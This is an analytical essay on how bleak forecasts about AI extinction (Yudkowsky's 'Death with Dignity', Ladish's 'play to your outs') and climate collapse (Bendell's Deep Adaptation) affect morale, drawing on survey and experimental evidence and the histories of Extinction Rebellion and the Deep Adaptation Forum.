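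Ladish thought this was the same strategy as Yudkowsky's with a better attitude. He had searched online for "dying with dignity" and found pages about terminally ill patients choosing to end their lives. He pictured such a patient as peaceful and no longer fighting, and a player looking for outs as careful and engaged. He also wanted to keep hope, though Yudkowsky had warned readers not to invest too much emotion in it. Ladish enjoyed thinking about a wonderful future, and it helped him get up in the morning. He thought people could do this while knowing the odds were terrible.

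Playing to outs might mean spending most of one's time looking for them. Ladish suggested searching for new approaches to alignment, finding exceptionally talented researchers, and working on policies that would slow the race between AI companies. He was confident that Yudkowsky's phrase was bad for him, but much less confident that his own would suit people in general.

### What the card game leaves out

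Magic players can know every card in their deck, but Joe Collman, a commenter, objected that people working on AI don't know all their outs and never will. They may mistake an unworkable plan for an out, or assume that the few outs they have thought of are most of the ones that exist. In trying to use those, they may destroy others they never noticed. Collman recommended that anyone adopting the phrase first imagine somebody repeatedly screaming at them that they don't know all their outs.

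Another commenter pointed out that one possible out is for the next few turns to go better than the player expects. To use it, she should play well and keep her options open, which is close to what Yudkowsky recommended. Ladish agreed that outs are hard to find and admitted that he didn't currently know of any, so he worked on things that an out might require. This approach retains little of the card player's method except the habit of looking for a way to win, although Ladish might say that this habit was what he wanted to preserve.

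His critics worried more about reckless plans. Ladish had written that most crazy or violent plans are unlikely to work and that his phrase did not give anyone permission to carry them out. One reader objected that doing enormous damage is much easier than solving alignment. If one reckless plan does as much harm as twenty good plans do good, a slogan that inspires nineteen good plans and one reckless one makes things worse. Ladish called this a legitimate concern but replied that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out, citing the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. The example is not very reassuring, since Aum's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands.

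A plan can also be reckless without being violent or likely to fail. One commenter observed that life differs from a card game, in which any win is better than any loss and the player should do whatever gives her the highest chance of winning. A drastic action that improves humanity's chance of survival by two percentage points might be worth a lot of pain, but one that improves it by 0.02 points might not be. Someone playing to outs may see that an action is the best one available and forget to ask whether its benefit justifies the harm.

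Yudkowsky's word "dignity" has the advantage of suggesting restraint, and people can often tell that a scheme is undignified before they have worked out its consequences. But the word is vague, and people who think it undignified to make a fuss might keep quiet when they ought to raise the alarm.

Another commenter doubted that Ladish's idea would work for many people at once. A card player controls her whole hand, but he imagined a hundred people with no shared leadership, each playing to their own outs and often working at cross-purposes. To win regulation, one group might publicly accuse AI companies of endangering everyone, while another quietly builds trust with the same companies so that they will listen to a warning later. Either plan might work alone, but each makes the other harder.

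Another commenter compared the work he favoured to tidying a program when nobody knows where the bugs are. Many people can tidy without agreeing on which bug matters most. But tidying helps only up to a point, and somebody eventually has to look for the bug. A field probably needs some people tidying and others searching, and they need to talk to one another so that the searchers don't undo the tidying.

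Some commenters preferred Yudkowsky's phrase because it was more uncomfortable to hear. One suspected a "subtle denial" in playing to outs. Another thought that if humanity survives, it will probably be because of some miracle at a moment of crisis. This commenter thought the people who have to use that miracle should face the likelihood of death while the danger still seems distant, so that they aren't panicking for the first time when the crisis comes.

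One reader had gone through a period of mourning and acceptance in October 2017. He thought it had been important for him, but it was not the right mood for his hour-to-hour work. He expected that many people who had taken in Yudkowsky's warnings would then do better work if they thought day to day about outs, the remaining ways to succeed.

A commenter called Jack, who had not fully read either post, suggested asking which phrase is best for a particular person instead of which is best overall. This is sensible advice about private motivation, and it agrees with what Ladish had said about his own preference. But it doesn't settle what a leader should say in public, where everyone hears the same words. It also doesn't resolve the objection about cross-purposes, since people using the phrases that help them most could still get in each other's way.

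### Which objections depend on the forecast

Yudkowsky's critics rely less on his forecast being wrong than Bendell's critics do on Bendell's. Ladish accepted terrible odds for the sake of argument, and AI_WAIFU ignored the odds.

| Objection | Main subject | If the forecast is right |
|---|---|---|
| Rebellion is pointless | Forecast | Fails, because governments can still reduce harm |
| Predicting collapse costs the movement credibility | Forecast | Mostly fails, though people may still disbelieve a true warning |
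| Expecting collapse shortens planning | Forecast | Mostly fails, because shorter plans may be sensible |
| Bendell's paper neglects justice | Content | Holds, and matters more |
| "Dying with dignity" sounds like giving up | Wording | Holds, but a new phrase could fix it |
| Nobody knows all the outs | Method | Holds |
| Playing to outs invites reckless plans | Wording and method | Holds |
| Separate outs put people at cross-purposes | Method | Holds |

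The harm done by demotivation depends on whether failure can still be prevented. If nobody can prevent collapse, a campaigner loses nothing by giving up on preventing it, but she can still do harm if she also stops helping her neighbours prepare. If survival is unlikely but possible, every researcher who gives up makes it less likely. By Yudkowsky's own measure, losing someone who would have added half a bit is a loss of half a bit however bad the odds are, so he has a strong reason to care whether his phrase discourages people.

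Yudkowsky could drop the phrase "death with dignity" without changing his forecast or his strategy. Rewording would help Bendell less, because people who find his paper discouraging may be reacting to its prediction. Neither man can tell from his own text whether it makes people quit, since some people work harder when they think they are losing and others stop.

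## What surveys and experiments show about expecting failure

Social scientists have studied whether people do less about climate change when they think nobody can stop it. Most of their studies involve members of the public, who answer a survey once or read a single message. Many of Bendell's and Yudkowsky's readers had worked on climate change or AI risk for years, so the results may not apply to them.

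Most people are not fatalists about the climate. Ipsos' *Climate fatalism grips young people worldwide* describes a poll of 20,000 people in 27 countries, in which a fifth of those under 35 said it was too late to fix climate change. The poll does not show how this belief affects the people who hold it.

### The survey of 50,000 people

In a critique on the Scientists' Warning website, Nicholas, Hall and Schmidt accused Deep Adaptation of demotivating climate campaigners. Their main evidence was a study by Mayer and Smith (2019). *Unstoppable climate change?* used two international surveys, one of them from Eurobarometer, the European Union's polling programme. Together the surveys covered more than 50,000 people in 48 countries. The study compared people's beliefs about climate change with whether they had changed their behaviour and whether they would pay to address the problem.

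People who saw climate change as dangerous were more likely to act and to accept the cost. People who thought it unstoppable were less likely to do either, and this belief also seemed to weaken the link between seeing the danger and responding to it. Mayer and Smith recommended describing climate change as difficult but solvable.

The critics quoted the finding that fatalists were "less likely" to act, but did not say how much less likely. The size matters because with 50,000 respondents, even a small difference can be statistically significant. Mayer and Smith used one simple measure of behaviour because people in poorer countries may be unable to buy things like solar panels. That measure makes countries easier to compare but shows little about how much each person did. In one of the surveys, only 37.7% of the people approached took part, and Eurobarometer does not publish its response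 rates.

The study also applies imperfectly to Bendell's readers. Mayer and Smith define climate fatalism as the belief that climate change is unstoppable, together with a related feeling of being unable to make an impact. People who feel powerless can be expected to do less, but someone who expects collapse and agrees with Bendell that people can still reduce the suffering may not feel powerless.

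Measures of action can also miss efforts to prepare for climate change. In a survey about addressing climate change, a woman who stops trying to cut her emissions and spends her weekends setting up a food store for her street might well count as someone who has given up.

### Why a correlation cannot settle it

Even if fatalists did much less about climate change than other people, that would not show that fatalism makes people inactive. Someone who doesn't want to give up flying may decide it is too late because that is comforting, in which case the inaction came first. And some people call climate change unstoppable because they think it is natural, which gives them a reason to do nothing about emissions that has little to do with despair.

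Something else, such as poverty, may also cause both the belief and the inaction. Imagine a town of 400 poor tenants and 600 better-off homeowners. Half the tenants think climate change is unstoppable, but only a fifth of the homeowners do. Tenants have less money and less control over their homes, so 20% of them have taken some action, compared with 60% of homeowners. Even if fatalists in each group act as often as everyone else in it, fatalists across the town act less often because a larger share of them are tenants.

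A researcher who surveyed the whole town would find that 35% of fatalists had acted, compared with 48% of the others. The gap would exist only because more of the fatalists are tenants. She could remove it by comparing tenants only with other tenants, but only if she had asked about housing. Researchers can adjust for income, education and trust in the same way, but they can never be sure they have measured everything that matters.

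To find out whether a belief changes behaviour, researchers need to change the belief in some people and not in others. Choosing the people at random should make the two groups alike in other respects. Researchers can't easily make someone a fatalist, so they usually test the effects of messages instead.

### Fear appeals

In his reply to the critics, Bendell called the survey's finding "a really important issue which needs serious attention". He wrote that even if the finding were right, people should still discuss collapse, but they would need to learn how to do it without causing harm. He cited *Appealing to Fear*, by Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), as evidence that expecting bad outcomes can motivate people.

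A fear appeal is a message that describes the harm people will suffer if they don't follow its advice, such as a warning that smokers who don't quit may get lung cancer. Tannenbaum and colleagues combined results from 127 articles on fear appeals, covering 27,372 people in 248 separate samples. Each experiment compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none, and measured their attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

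The average effect, d, was 0.29, meaning that the two groups' average scores differed by 0.29 times the typical spread of scores within a group. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the frightening message was more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group. Tannenbaum and colleagues identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. In the 21 samples that allowed the comparison, very frightening messages worked about as well as moderately frightening ones.

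Bendell was right that this is evidence against a general rule that frightening people paralyses them. But a fear appeal is a warning about a danger people can still avoid, and in his 2018 paper he told readers that they could not avoid collapse.

Tannenbaum and colleagues compared frightening messages with and without an efficacy statement, which assures people that they can do what the message recommends or that doing it will help. Both kinds of message worked, but the effect was about twice as large with the statement (0.43) as without it (0.21).

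Leaving out an efficacy statement is different from denying that anything works. A poster that says only that smoking kills still lets smokers assume that quitting will help. A poster that matched the premise of Bendell's original paper would tell them they already have incurable cancer. Tannenbaum and colleagues give no separate average for messages like that, and the figure of 0.21 may well be too high for such messages.

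Individual experiments in the collection had conflicting results. In a 2009 experiment by Wong and Cappella, with almost 280 people in each comparison, the frightening message had no effect (−0.01) on people who got little assurance about the response and a large effect (0.81) on people who got more. But in a 1987 experiment by Wurtele and Maddux, with only 40 people in each comparison, the frightening message had its largest effect (1.42) when it came with no efficacy statement.

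The comparison between 0.43 and 0.21 has the same weakness as the survey. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared different experiments, and those with efficacy statements may have differed in other ways. They advised readers to treat most such comparisons as correlational.

Most of the experiments were about health. Only 13 samples concerned the environment or society, and the effect in those was 0.24, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.45. About four-fifths of the samples measured the result on the same day. The 27 that waited more than two weeks showed no sign of a smaller effect, but they too tested the effect of a message rather than a whole outlook on the future. Campaigning takes repeated action, and fear had less effect on repeated actions (0.21) than on one-time actions such as getting vaccinated (0.43).

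The research supports Bendell most strongly on preparing for collapse. A reader who is frightened by a forecast of food shortages, and then learns how her street could grow and store food, knows of both a danger and a way to respond to it. The research gives much less reason to expect her to keep campaigning for emissions cuts, because Bendell has told her that they won't prevent the collapse.

### A gloomy message in 63 countries

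The largest experiment on the subject compared ways of encouraging people to act on climate change. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 short messages or exercises, or to a control group that read a passage of literature. One of the 11 was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change.

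| Outcome | Measure | Effect of the gloomy message |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Four statements, scored from 0 to 100 | None on average |
| Support for climate policies | Nine statements, scored from 0 to 100 | None on average, but lower support among people with low or moderate belief in climate change |
| Sharing climate information on social media | Willing or not | 12.1% more sharing |
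| Planting trees | Up to eight pages of a dull number-sorting task, with a real tree for each page | Fewer trees |

No other intervention increased sharing as much. But sharing a post takes almost no effort, whereas planting the trees took time and concentration. Writing in Scientific American, the researchers concluded that both sides of the argument about gloom had a point, since it can help spread the word but can also discourage people, as Michael Mann had warned. They suggested that, faced with such a huge problem, people may have thought planting a few trees was futile.

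That may be true, but the fall in tree planting could have other causes. The interventions that reduced it were also the ones that took longest, and the planting task came at the end, when people may have been running out of time or patience. These interventions included a friendly appeal to work together and a letter to a child, to be read in the future, neither of which depends on gloom. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time people had spent, some of the reductions remained, and five interventions, not including the gloomy message, now increased planting.

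The task was also better at detecting harm than benefit. Half the participants completed all eight pages, so a message that motivated them further could not have raised their scores.

In the tournament, the gloomy message made people more willing to share climate information but reduced the number of trees they planted. Yet in every group, people who were willing to share also planted more trees, probably because people who care about the climate tend to do both. That correlation doesn't mean a message that increases sharing will also increase planting.

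In a linked study, the researchers asked academics and members of the public to predict the American results. The academics did better than the public on beliefs and policy support, but on tree planting neither group predicted more accurately than simple rules such as assuming that nothing would have any effect. This should make people wary of confident predictions about how bleak news affects an audience, whether from Mann or Bendell.

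The gloomy message was about how bad the consequences of climate change could be. A person can believe this message and still think governments could prevent most of those consequences, so the tournament did not directly test the belief that failure is certain.

### Feelings, intentions and costly action

Later experiments suggest that imagining a terrible future can motivate people who think it is avoidable. Sinclair and colleagues' *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025) describes another tournament, this one among people who accepted that humans are causing climate change. According to Vote Earth Now's *What behavioral strategies motivate climate action?*, one of the two exercises that most increased people's intentions to act was imagining living through a bad future that could follow if the problem isn't dealt with. Telling people their carbon footprints,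 a popular method with environmental organisations, did not motivate them to change their behaviour.

Intentions are easier to change than behaviour. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents either a factual climate report or an AI-written letter from a person in the future, who in some letters appeared to be the parent's own child. Both kinds of letter raised parents' concern for future generations more than the report did, but neither had a detectable effect on their support for climate policies or their donations to an environmental charity.

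Donations were also hard to shift in ScienceUpFirst's *registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most cited climate messages*, a study of 13,000 Americans. Persuasive messages changed people's beliefs about climate change but not how much they donated.

These results weaken the claims of both sides. If a moving letter from their own child doesn't lead parents to donate more, a single bleak article probably won't make many active people passive. But for the same reason, an experiment in which a bleak message did no harm would not show that years of expecting collapse are harmless.

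Some writers are more certain than the evidence allows. The commentary *I have no future* calls doomism dangerous because it produces despair that "undermines action". This may happen to some people, but the experiments so far have mostly tested frightening news, which is only one part of doomism.

A planned study, Bilén's *Climate Doom and Policy Support*, addresses the question more directly. It is a registered experiment with a representative sample of Americans, due to end in January 2027. It examines what people expect to happen to society in the long run, including the effects of climate change, and how they see scientific projections. It could show whether changing people's forecasts changes the policies they support, although supporting a policy in a survey takes little effort.

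### From the public to committed campaigners

People who do little about climate change have little to stop doing if they lose hope. Campaigners may have friends, a reputation and perhaps a salary tied to the work, and these could keep them going after they lose hope. Or they may have made sacrifices for years because they expected to win, and then stop when they no longer expect to. An average across the public can't show which reaction is more common among campaigners, because they make up so little of the sample.

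Reading a message is also very different from living with a belief. The tournament's organisers asked for interventions that took no more than five minutes on average. Bendell wanted people to spend much longer grieving and working out what to do, and to do it with others. Somebody who reads a gloomy message alone on a screen lacks that company, though many people who downloaded Bendell's paper probably lacked it too.

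Surveys of people who have held the stance for years have a different weakness. People who found it unbearable may have left the movement, leaving mostly those who cope well to answer the questions. This applies to surveys of Deep Adaptation participants and climate activists.

The evidence bears most directly on the charge that bleak forecasts make ordinary people less willing to act. The survey is consistent with that charge but can't establish it, and the tournament gives it some support when the action takes effort. Neither study shows that committed people quit or carry on with less energy. The researchers also didn't test whether people who expect collapse move to less useful work. That would require measuring both preparation and prevention and deciding how much each is worth.

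None of these experiments tested a message about extinction from AI, and their results are hard to apply to one. Most people can do something small about their own emissions, but few can do the same about AI alignment. Yudkowsky was also writing mainly for people already working on the problem, and he offered them a response that would help a little. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared messages with and without reassurance, so their averages can't show how people react to being told that their efforts will help but probably not enough.

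A direct test would randomly assign new campaign volunteers to discussion groups that treated failure as either likely or avoidable. Researchers would give both groups the same support and count the hours they worked over the following year. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.21 standard deviations, they would need about 360 people in each group. A large climate organisation could recruit that many, but it would have to risk discouraging half of them.

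## Effects on the climate movement's morale and recruitment

Without a trial like that, the best evidence about committed campaigners comes from two groups that took up Bendell's ideas in different ways. XR was organising mass protests while his paper spread among its leaders, and the Deep Adaptation Forum brought together people who already expected collapse.

### How the paper reached Extinction Rebellion

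XR's founders had their idea before *Deep Adaptation* came out. One of them, Clare Farrell, told Strickler that they agreed on the concept in late spring 2018 (*Extinction Rebellion cofounder Clare Farrell on moving from hope to action*). But some of XR's leaders read the paper very early. Bendell and Cavé published emails that four of them had sent to the BBC (*Does anticipating societal collapse motivate pro-social behaviours?*, 2020). Sarah Lunnon, of XR's political circle, recalled reading *Deep Adaptation* in June 2018, a month before its release, so she either saw a draft or misremembered the date.

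On 15 April 2019, Bendell gave the opening speech of XR's "international rebellion" at Oxford Circus in London. He told the crowd that they were rebelling because it was right to slow climate change and save what they could, and that they had not come with a vision of a "fairy-tale future" in which they had fixed the climate. In a chapter for XR's handbook, *This Is Not a Drill*, he called bold emissions cuts necessary but said people must also prepare for "what is now inevitable" (quoted in Joost de Moor, *Postapocalyptic narratives in climate activism*, 2021).

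People disagree about how much Bendell influenced Extinction Rebellion (XR). Scientists' Warning said "Deep Adaptation" had "significantly impacted the ideology and strategy" of groups like XR. Bendell replied that he had spoken at one XR event, had never been a spokesperson, and that XR "has not adopted DA". After the speech he had turned down a Channel 4 News interview because his views differed from XR's message.

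Bendell was closer to XR than this reply suggests. According to the Deep Adaptation Forum's *DAF 101* (2020), he and an assistant had been advising XR and other groups since autumn 2018. The Forum suspended this service when he left its core team in September 2020. Gail Bradbrook, a co-founder of XR, told the BBC that the paper had been "deeply influential across XR", although not everyone there accepted that collapse was inevitable. In *Let's tell the moodsplainers they're wrong and then get back to work* (2023), Bendell wrote that views that leading climatologists dismiss as doomism had inspired XR's rise.

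Both sides can be partly right, because the paper affected what some XR leaders believed much more than what XR demanded. XR called on the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions to net zero by 2025, which is a demand for mitigation. Its approach to recruitment came partly from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth. Wicked Leeks' *Rebel for life* (2019) reports that her figure of 3.5% of the population, about two million people in Britain, shaped XR's efforts to bring more people onto the streets. In May 2021, at an event promoting XR in the United States, Bendell was still asking it to campaign more on adaptation (*Jem Bendell presents to Extinction Rebellion on honesty about disruptions ahead*).

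The paper eventually became part of an argument about strategy. A February 2022 book review in The Ecologist said that XR's debates were often between long-standing members influenced by the paper and members who wanted to dismantle "fossil fuel capitalism" quickly enough to make deep adaptation unnecessary.

There is some evidence that "Deep Adaptation" brought people into Extinction Rebellion (XR). Andrew Medhurst was working for a pension company in late 2018 when the paper made him question why he was doing that job. XR gave him a new purpose, and he became its finance director. "Giving up? No chance!" he told the BBC. Rupert Read, an XR spokesperson, said the paper had motivated many people to join. Neither man gave a number, and both were defending a paper they admired. Another protester wrote in Impakter that XR attracted them because it was honest about the coming breakdown and asked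 a lot of its supporters. This shows that a bleak message can attract people, but the protester was also responding to a plan to block five bridges over the Thames.

### Inside the Deep Adaptation Forum

Bendell started a Facebook group on 3 March 2019 and launched the Forum soon afterwards. He wrote in *Positive Deep Adaptation group on Facebook* (2019) that many of the people contacting him were retired or busy with jobs and families, and needed somewhere simple to talk. The Forum's Professions' Network was for people who wanted to work together on projects.

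The Facebook group had about 10,000 members in early 2020 and just over 12,000 by the end of that year. About 70% of them posted, commented or reacted to posts, and a third lived in the United States. By then the Professions' Network had more than 3,000 members and the newsletter more than 8,000 readers. Many people probably belonged to more than one of these, so adding the figures together would overstate the community's size.

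In 2022 the Deep Adaptation Forum described the Facebook group as still growing. The Forum's calendar for February 2026 lists a monthly meeting for facilitators, so it was evidently still active, but the calendar doesn't show how many people take part. The Facebook group's membership wouldn't show this either, because people who lose interest in a group often don't bother to leave it.

Much of the Deep Adaptation Forum's activity is conversation. Volunteers host weekly video calls where people can share difficult emotions, and *Views on Unlearning and Radical Collective Change in the Deep Adaptation Forum* (Cavé, 2022) describes two kinds of circle in detail. In a Deep Relating circle, members speak only about what they are experiencing in the moment, such as a physical sensation, an emotion or a thought, and try to notice when they want to explain or justify it. A woman who has just read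 about a failed harvest might say that her chest feels tight and she is afraid, without predicting when the shops will run out of food.

Earth Listening circles meet every week for 90 minutes. After a check-in, a facilitator leads a meditation about "listening to the Earth", and members then share what came to them. Other groups are more practical, including one that discusses what Deep Adaptation could mean for business and finance. By the end of 2020 there were 18 affiliated groups, from Norway to South Africa. The Forum also pays for a website where people can find counsellors and coaches.

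Facilitators hope these practices will protect other people as well as comfort members. The Forum fears that panic about collapse could lead people to turn on outsiders or even support fascism. *Group facilitation on societal disruption and collapse*, an article based on facilitators' own experience, argues that carefully run gatherings can make damaging responses less likely.

The Facebook group discouraged debate about climate science and emissions cuts. Bendell said this applied whether someone wanted to predict human extinction or a successful transition, or to argue for right-wing denial. He wanted a small space where people who already expected collapse could discuss what to do about it. According to *Deep Adaptation & its critics* (2020), people had to affirm a belief about societal collapse to join.

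These rules suit a support group, but a member who starts to doubt the forecast has to look elsewhere for arguments against it, and may then have little reason to come back. The rules also affect any survey of the group, because they keep out people who reject the forecast.

### What members said it did for them

Bendell and Dorian Cavé, a member of the Forum's core team, sent two surveys to more than 10,000 people in the Forum's networks to test the belief that predictions of catastrophe make people apathetic. The first survey, in January and February 2020, received 168 responses, and the second, that May, received 107. Even if nobody answered both, fewer than 3% of the people invited took part.

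Those who replied were mostly positive. Bendell and Cavé report that 73.2% felt less isolated because they took part. They also report that 22.3% felt less apathetic and 2% felt more apathetic. The remaining three-quarters or so reported no change, though some of them may never have been apathetic. In the first survey, 39.9% said the networks had been useful in their political activism, and 43.6% in their professional lives.

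Bendell and Cavé called the data preliminary but concluded that it ruled out any hypothesis that anticipating collapse "does not reduce apathy or motivate pro-social behaviour". The surveys can't support that conclusion. Everyone they invited was already involved in Deep Adaptation, so there was no comparison with people who had a more hopeful view. The questions were also about the effects of joining the Forum, which may differ from the effects of expecting collapse. Someone could become lonely and depressed after reading the paper, then feel better after meeting others who had read it. She would count as a success even if she was no happier than before reading the paper.

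Some of the comments fit this explanation. One respondent had stopped taking antidepressants because they no longer felt alone and close to despair. Another, who had campaigned for almost 40 years, said they would have become less willing to continue without the connections they had made. Both seem to be describing the value of company. The surveys show that some people can expect collapse and remain politically active, since 39.9% of the first group is about 67 people, but they can't show how common this is.

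The surveys also probably missed people who had left because they found the forecast unbearable. Bendell had founded the Forum and Cavé was on its staff, so both had a personal stake in the result.

Cavé later studied the Forum for a doctorate, with Bendell as one of his supervisors. His thesis, *Connecting to make a difference* (2023), used participatory action research, in which researchers try to improve a community while they study it. He was open about this, and wrote that researchers should examine their own biases rather than claim to be objective. In a progress report written after 25 interviews, he said that nearly everyone who had shared their experience with the project had found the Forum a rich source of learning.

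His 2022 report gives more detail about a few very involved members. It uses two surveys, one with 17 responses and the other with 15. Eight of the 17 came from the Earth Listening group, and all eight had attended more than 20 sessions. Five of them said they had become more confident, and four said the group had helped them understand themselves better or heal from trauma. Members of the business and finance group reported learning new ideas and methods, but fewer changes in how they lived or worked.

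In the other survey, Cavé asked whether taking part in the Forum helped to bring about radical change in society. Most respondents thought it did, if only on a tiny scale. A minority, mostly active members or volunteers, found the question meaningless or impossible to answer. Cavé suggested that people may get involved without expecting to change society. Those in the minority seem to have stopped depending on success, as Bendell recommends, but there were only a handful of them.

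Members polled in the Facebook group also valued community most. The Deep Adaptation Forum's *Dreaming DAF 2022* (2022) reports that 27% chose a sense of belonging and community as the most important thing they got from the group, compared with 17% who chose information about collapse. They most wanted more ways to meet members who lived nearby.

### Activists who think it may be too late

De Moor's research is more useful for judging morale in the wider movement, because he wasn't part of Bendell's community and most of the activists he met were still trying to cut emissions. Between 2017 and 2020 he did 46 interviews in Antwerp, Bristol, Hamburg, Malmö and Manchester. Four were with members of XR, and some were with officials and specialists who could tell him about local groups. He also spent five weeks observing a Bristol group he calls Carbon Free, which wanted its region to reach zero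 carbon by 2030.

He was looking for "postapocalyptic" environmentalism, the view that a catastrophe has already begun or that nobody can prevent it. He sought out groups that had started to work on adaptation, so he had a good chance of seeing any effect of this view on what activists do.

De Moor found the view almost everywhere, but it rarely changed a group's strategy. Most activists thought some disasters were unavoidable and others were not, and their mood varied from day to day. A member of Carbon Free said reaching zero carbon by 2030 was necessary, then added, "I believe it is not going to happen." This person was still committed to the work and thought success was possible.

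Some XR groups kept despair out of their planning meetings. They discussed how bad things might get only in informal or therapeutic settings, and then went back to organising protests. An XR member in Hamburg said it helped that everyone took the scale of the crisis for granted, so nobody had to discuss it. An activist in Malmö said staying busy might be a way of protecting herself from the "black horizon". Bendell might well call this implicative denial, but it kept people working on emissions, which he also says he wants.

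The Deep Adaptation Forum does almost the reverse, making room for grief and discouraging talk about mitigation. Both arrangements keep talk about grief separate from talk about mitigation, and many people may need both. An XR member, for example, could grieve on a Forum call and help plan a blockade the same week.

Some activists thought they would stop campaigning if they accepted that it was too late. One in Manchester said the belief that they could still succeed might be a delusion, but it was essential because people who give it up stop bothering. Other researchers found that accepting loss encouraged some activists. De Moor cites a 2020 study by Diana Stuart, which found that XR activists in Britain increasingly saw severe disruption as inevitable and drew from this a "radical hope" of saving what they still could.

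### Who stays, who leaves and who changes tasks

There is good evidence that some people stay in the movement. De Moor met many campaigners who doubted they would succeed, and XR's leaders described their own reasons for continuing. Bendell offered an explanation in his 2021 talk to XR: "Only thin convictions demand bright horizons to keep going." He thought people with deep convictions could last through a long period of disruption and death.

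Other people change what they do. After reading the paper, Lunnon reconsidered her involvement in traditional politics and became a more active campaigner. A Bristol activist developing a local farm told de Moor that the work was more about adapting to climate change than stopping it. A Transition Towns group in Antwerp had gradually come to focus on absorbing inevitable shocks. It worked with the city to plant greenery and replace hard surfaces so that its neighbourhood could cope better with heat and floods.

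Antwerp's example shows that a group's work depends on more than its forecast. The city had invited residents to help design adaptation measures and supported those who did. Activists elsewhere were interested in adaptation but had no obvious project, had little spare time, or suspected that it was an excuse for inaction. De Moor later told Mare, Leiden University's newspaper, that activists had often dismissed adaptation as an excuse for companies like Shell to do nothing.

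Changing tasks also doesn't always mean doing more. A month after releasing the paper, Bendell listed the ways he had seen people respond after accepting that collapse was coming. The first was to read and talk about it much more without significantly changing their behaviour (*After acceptance* (2018)). He based the list on people he knew, so it doesn't show how common this response was.

Researchers know almost nothing about people who leave the movement. De Moor studied active groups, and Bendell and Cavé surveyed people the Forum could still reach. Suppose 100 campaigners decide it is too late, and 40 of them quit. A researcher who visits their groups a year later will meet only the other 60 and may conclude that the belief does no harm. To measure its effect, she would have to interview all 100 before they made up their minds, keep in touch with those who quit, and compare the full group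 with similar campaigners who stayed optimistic.

### What can be attributed to the paper

XR grew very quickly after Bendell's paper appeared, but so did Fridays for Future, the school strikes that Greta Thunberg inspired. Fridays for Future had a different message, demanding that governments keep warming below 1.5°C. Its growth followed an unusually hot European summer and an alarming IPCC report, which would probably have helped XR even without Bendell's paper. The paper may have affected who joined XR or how committed they were, but there is no count of the people it brought in or drove away.

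The paper is just as hard to blame for XR's later troubles. *What Moment for Climate Activism* describes a wave of protest that began in late 2018 and stopped when the pandemic arrived. Campaigners couldn't hold mass street protests during a lockdown, however hopeful they felt. Bendell reported in *4 better or 4 worse?* (2023) that by April of that year many long-standing XR activists were reconsidering what to do next. He referred to "4 years of failure" to reduce emissions and protect nature, and thought XR had been too deferential to the establishment. He has also noted that judges were sending some protesters to prison for years. Someone who left XR at that point might have lost hope because of Bendell's forecast, but might also have been exhausted, disappointed or afraid of prison.

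Medhurst's case shows how hard it is to interpret even one person's decisions. In 2020 he credited Bendell's paper with helping to turn him from a bystander into an activist. By 2023 he was XR's former finance lead and was writing about new kinds of work that had grown out of the movement. He had changed roles at least twice, and only the first change is clearly connected to the paper.

Hopeful deadlines can damage morale too. Before the 2009 United Nations climate summit in Copenhagen, campaigners described it as the last chance to limit climate change, and record numbers protested. The summit failed, and according to research cited by de Moor, the movement did not recover until the approach to the Paris summit in 2015. That time, organisers lowered expectations by treating the summit as a step towards further action. XR and Fridays for Future later revived the "now or never" message.

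Britain missed XR's 2025 deadline for net zero. Members who never expected the country to meet it may have coped better than those who did, which would support Bendell's case for letting go of success. But de Moor's interviews ended in 2020, and neither he nor Cavé followed the same activists through to the deadline.

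## Effects on morale and recruitment in AI safety

One commenter on "Death with Dignity" wrote that the post "literally brought me to tears". Another said it had convinced them to start working on alignment. A third apparently took the joke title literally and asked how to help with MIRI's new strategy.

One reader described themselves as a skilled amateur programmer who knew about AI mainly from reading the forum. Another commenter tested their judgment by asking for five or six ways an AI safety conference could do more harm than good. The reader listed seven, including a charismatic speaker who draws money away from better projects and a bus crash that kills several key researchers. The commenter liked the answer and suggested that the reader pursue a career in movement-building.

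Jeffrey Ladish wanted people to think about "playing to your outs" instead of dying with dignity. In the comments on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he wrote that a leading alignment researcher he had spoken to the day before was less motivated because of Yudkowsky's constant talk of how every plan would fail. Ladish was fairly sure this effect was real but unsure how large it was. He admired Yudkowsky's skill at finding flaws in plans, but thought it did little to get people to propose good ones. He considered the shortage of people trying to make good plans a bigger problem than the risk of dangerous plans.

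These accounts show that Yudkowsky's pessimism discouraged some people and recruited others, but not which happened more often. Someone who read the post and chose a different career had little reason to leave a comment. The senior researcher was also reacting to Yudkowsky's repeated statements, so a gentler post in April might have made no difference to them. Being upset did not necessarily lead people to quit, and the reader who cried went on to ask for guidance that would help AI researchers avoid burnout.

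Counting the two kinds of reader wouldn't settle the matter either. If the post brought in ten beginners but made one leading researcher lose six months of good work, the field might be worse off that year and better off five years later, once some of the beginners had learned the subject.

A few readers became desperate. One, who thought a cornered rat should always fight, asked about plans that people had rejected as too risky. Another proposed pairing up researchers so that one controlled an electrode in the other's pleasure centres. Someone who defended breaking ethical rules for a tiny chance of success was told to exhale, step back, and avoid damaging the reputations of people who were watching for a real opportunity. The tamest idea was to run for office in a small voting district, give the experiment four months at most, and move on to larger districts if it worked. MIRI turned to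 politics the following year.

### Help with living under a bleak forecast

The reader who had cried guessed that between 10% and 40% of AI researchers were "hurt pretty badly" by thinking about doom every day. A member of Scientist Rebellion, a group of scientists who break the law in climate protests, told the AI researchers that climate activists had already had the same problem.

Some of the activist's colleagues had become so suicidally depressed that they could no longer do anything, and the group had come to see this as one of the main threats to its work. It set up task forces and training, and changed how it did almost everything. Members asked themselves which useful activities gave them energy, which harmed them, and how to change their activism so they could keep it up for at least another decade. The activist recommended several resources, including the book *Active Hope*, whose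 approach Bendell had half endorsed.

The activist said all this was working, and that the group had found people could be hopeful enough to act without being optimistic. The activist gave no figures, but thought society could collapse within ten years and, like many colleagues, was deliberately getting arrested to prevent it. The climate group had also come to treat its members' mental health as a shared resource that somebody had to look after. This idea is missing from Yudkowsky's post, whose main advice to a distressed reader is to break down in private or with a trusted friend.

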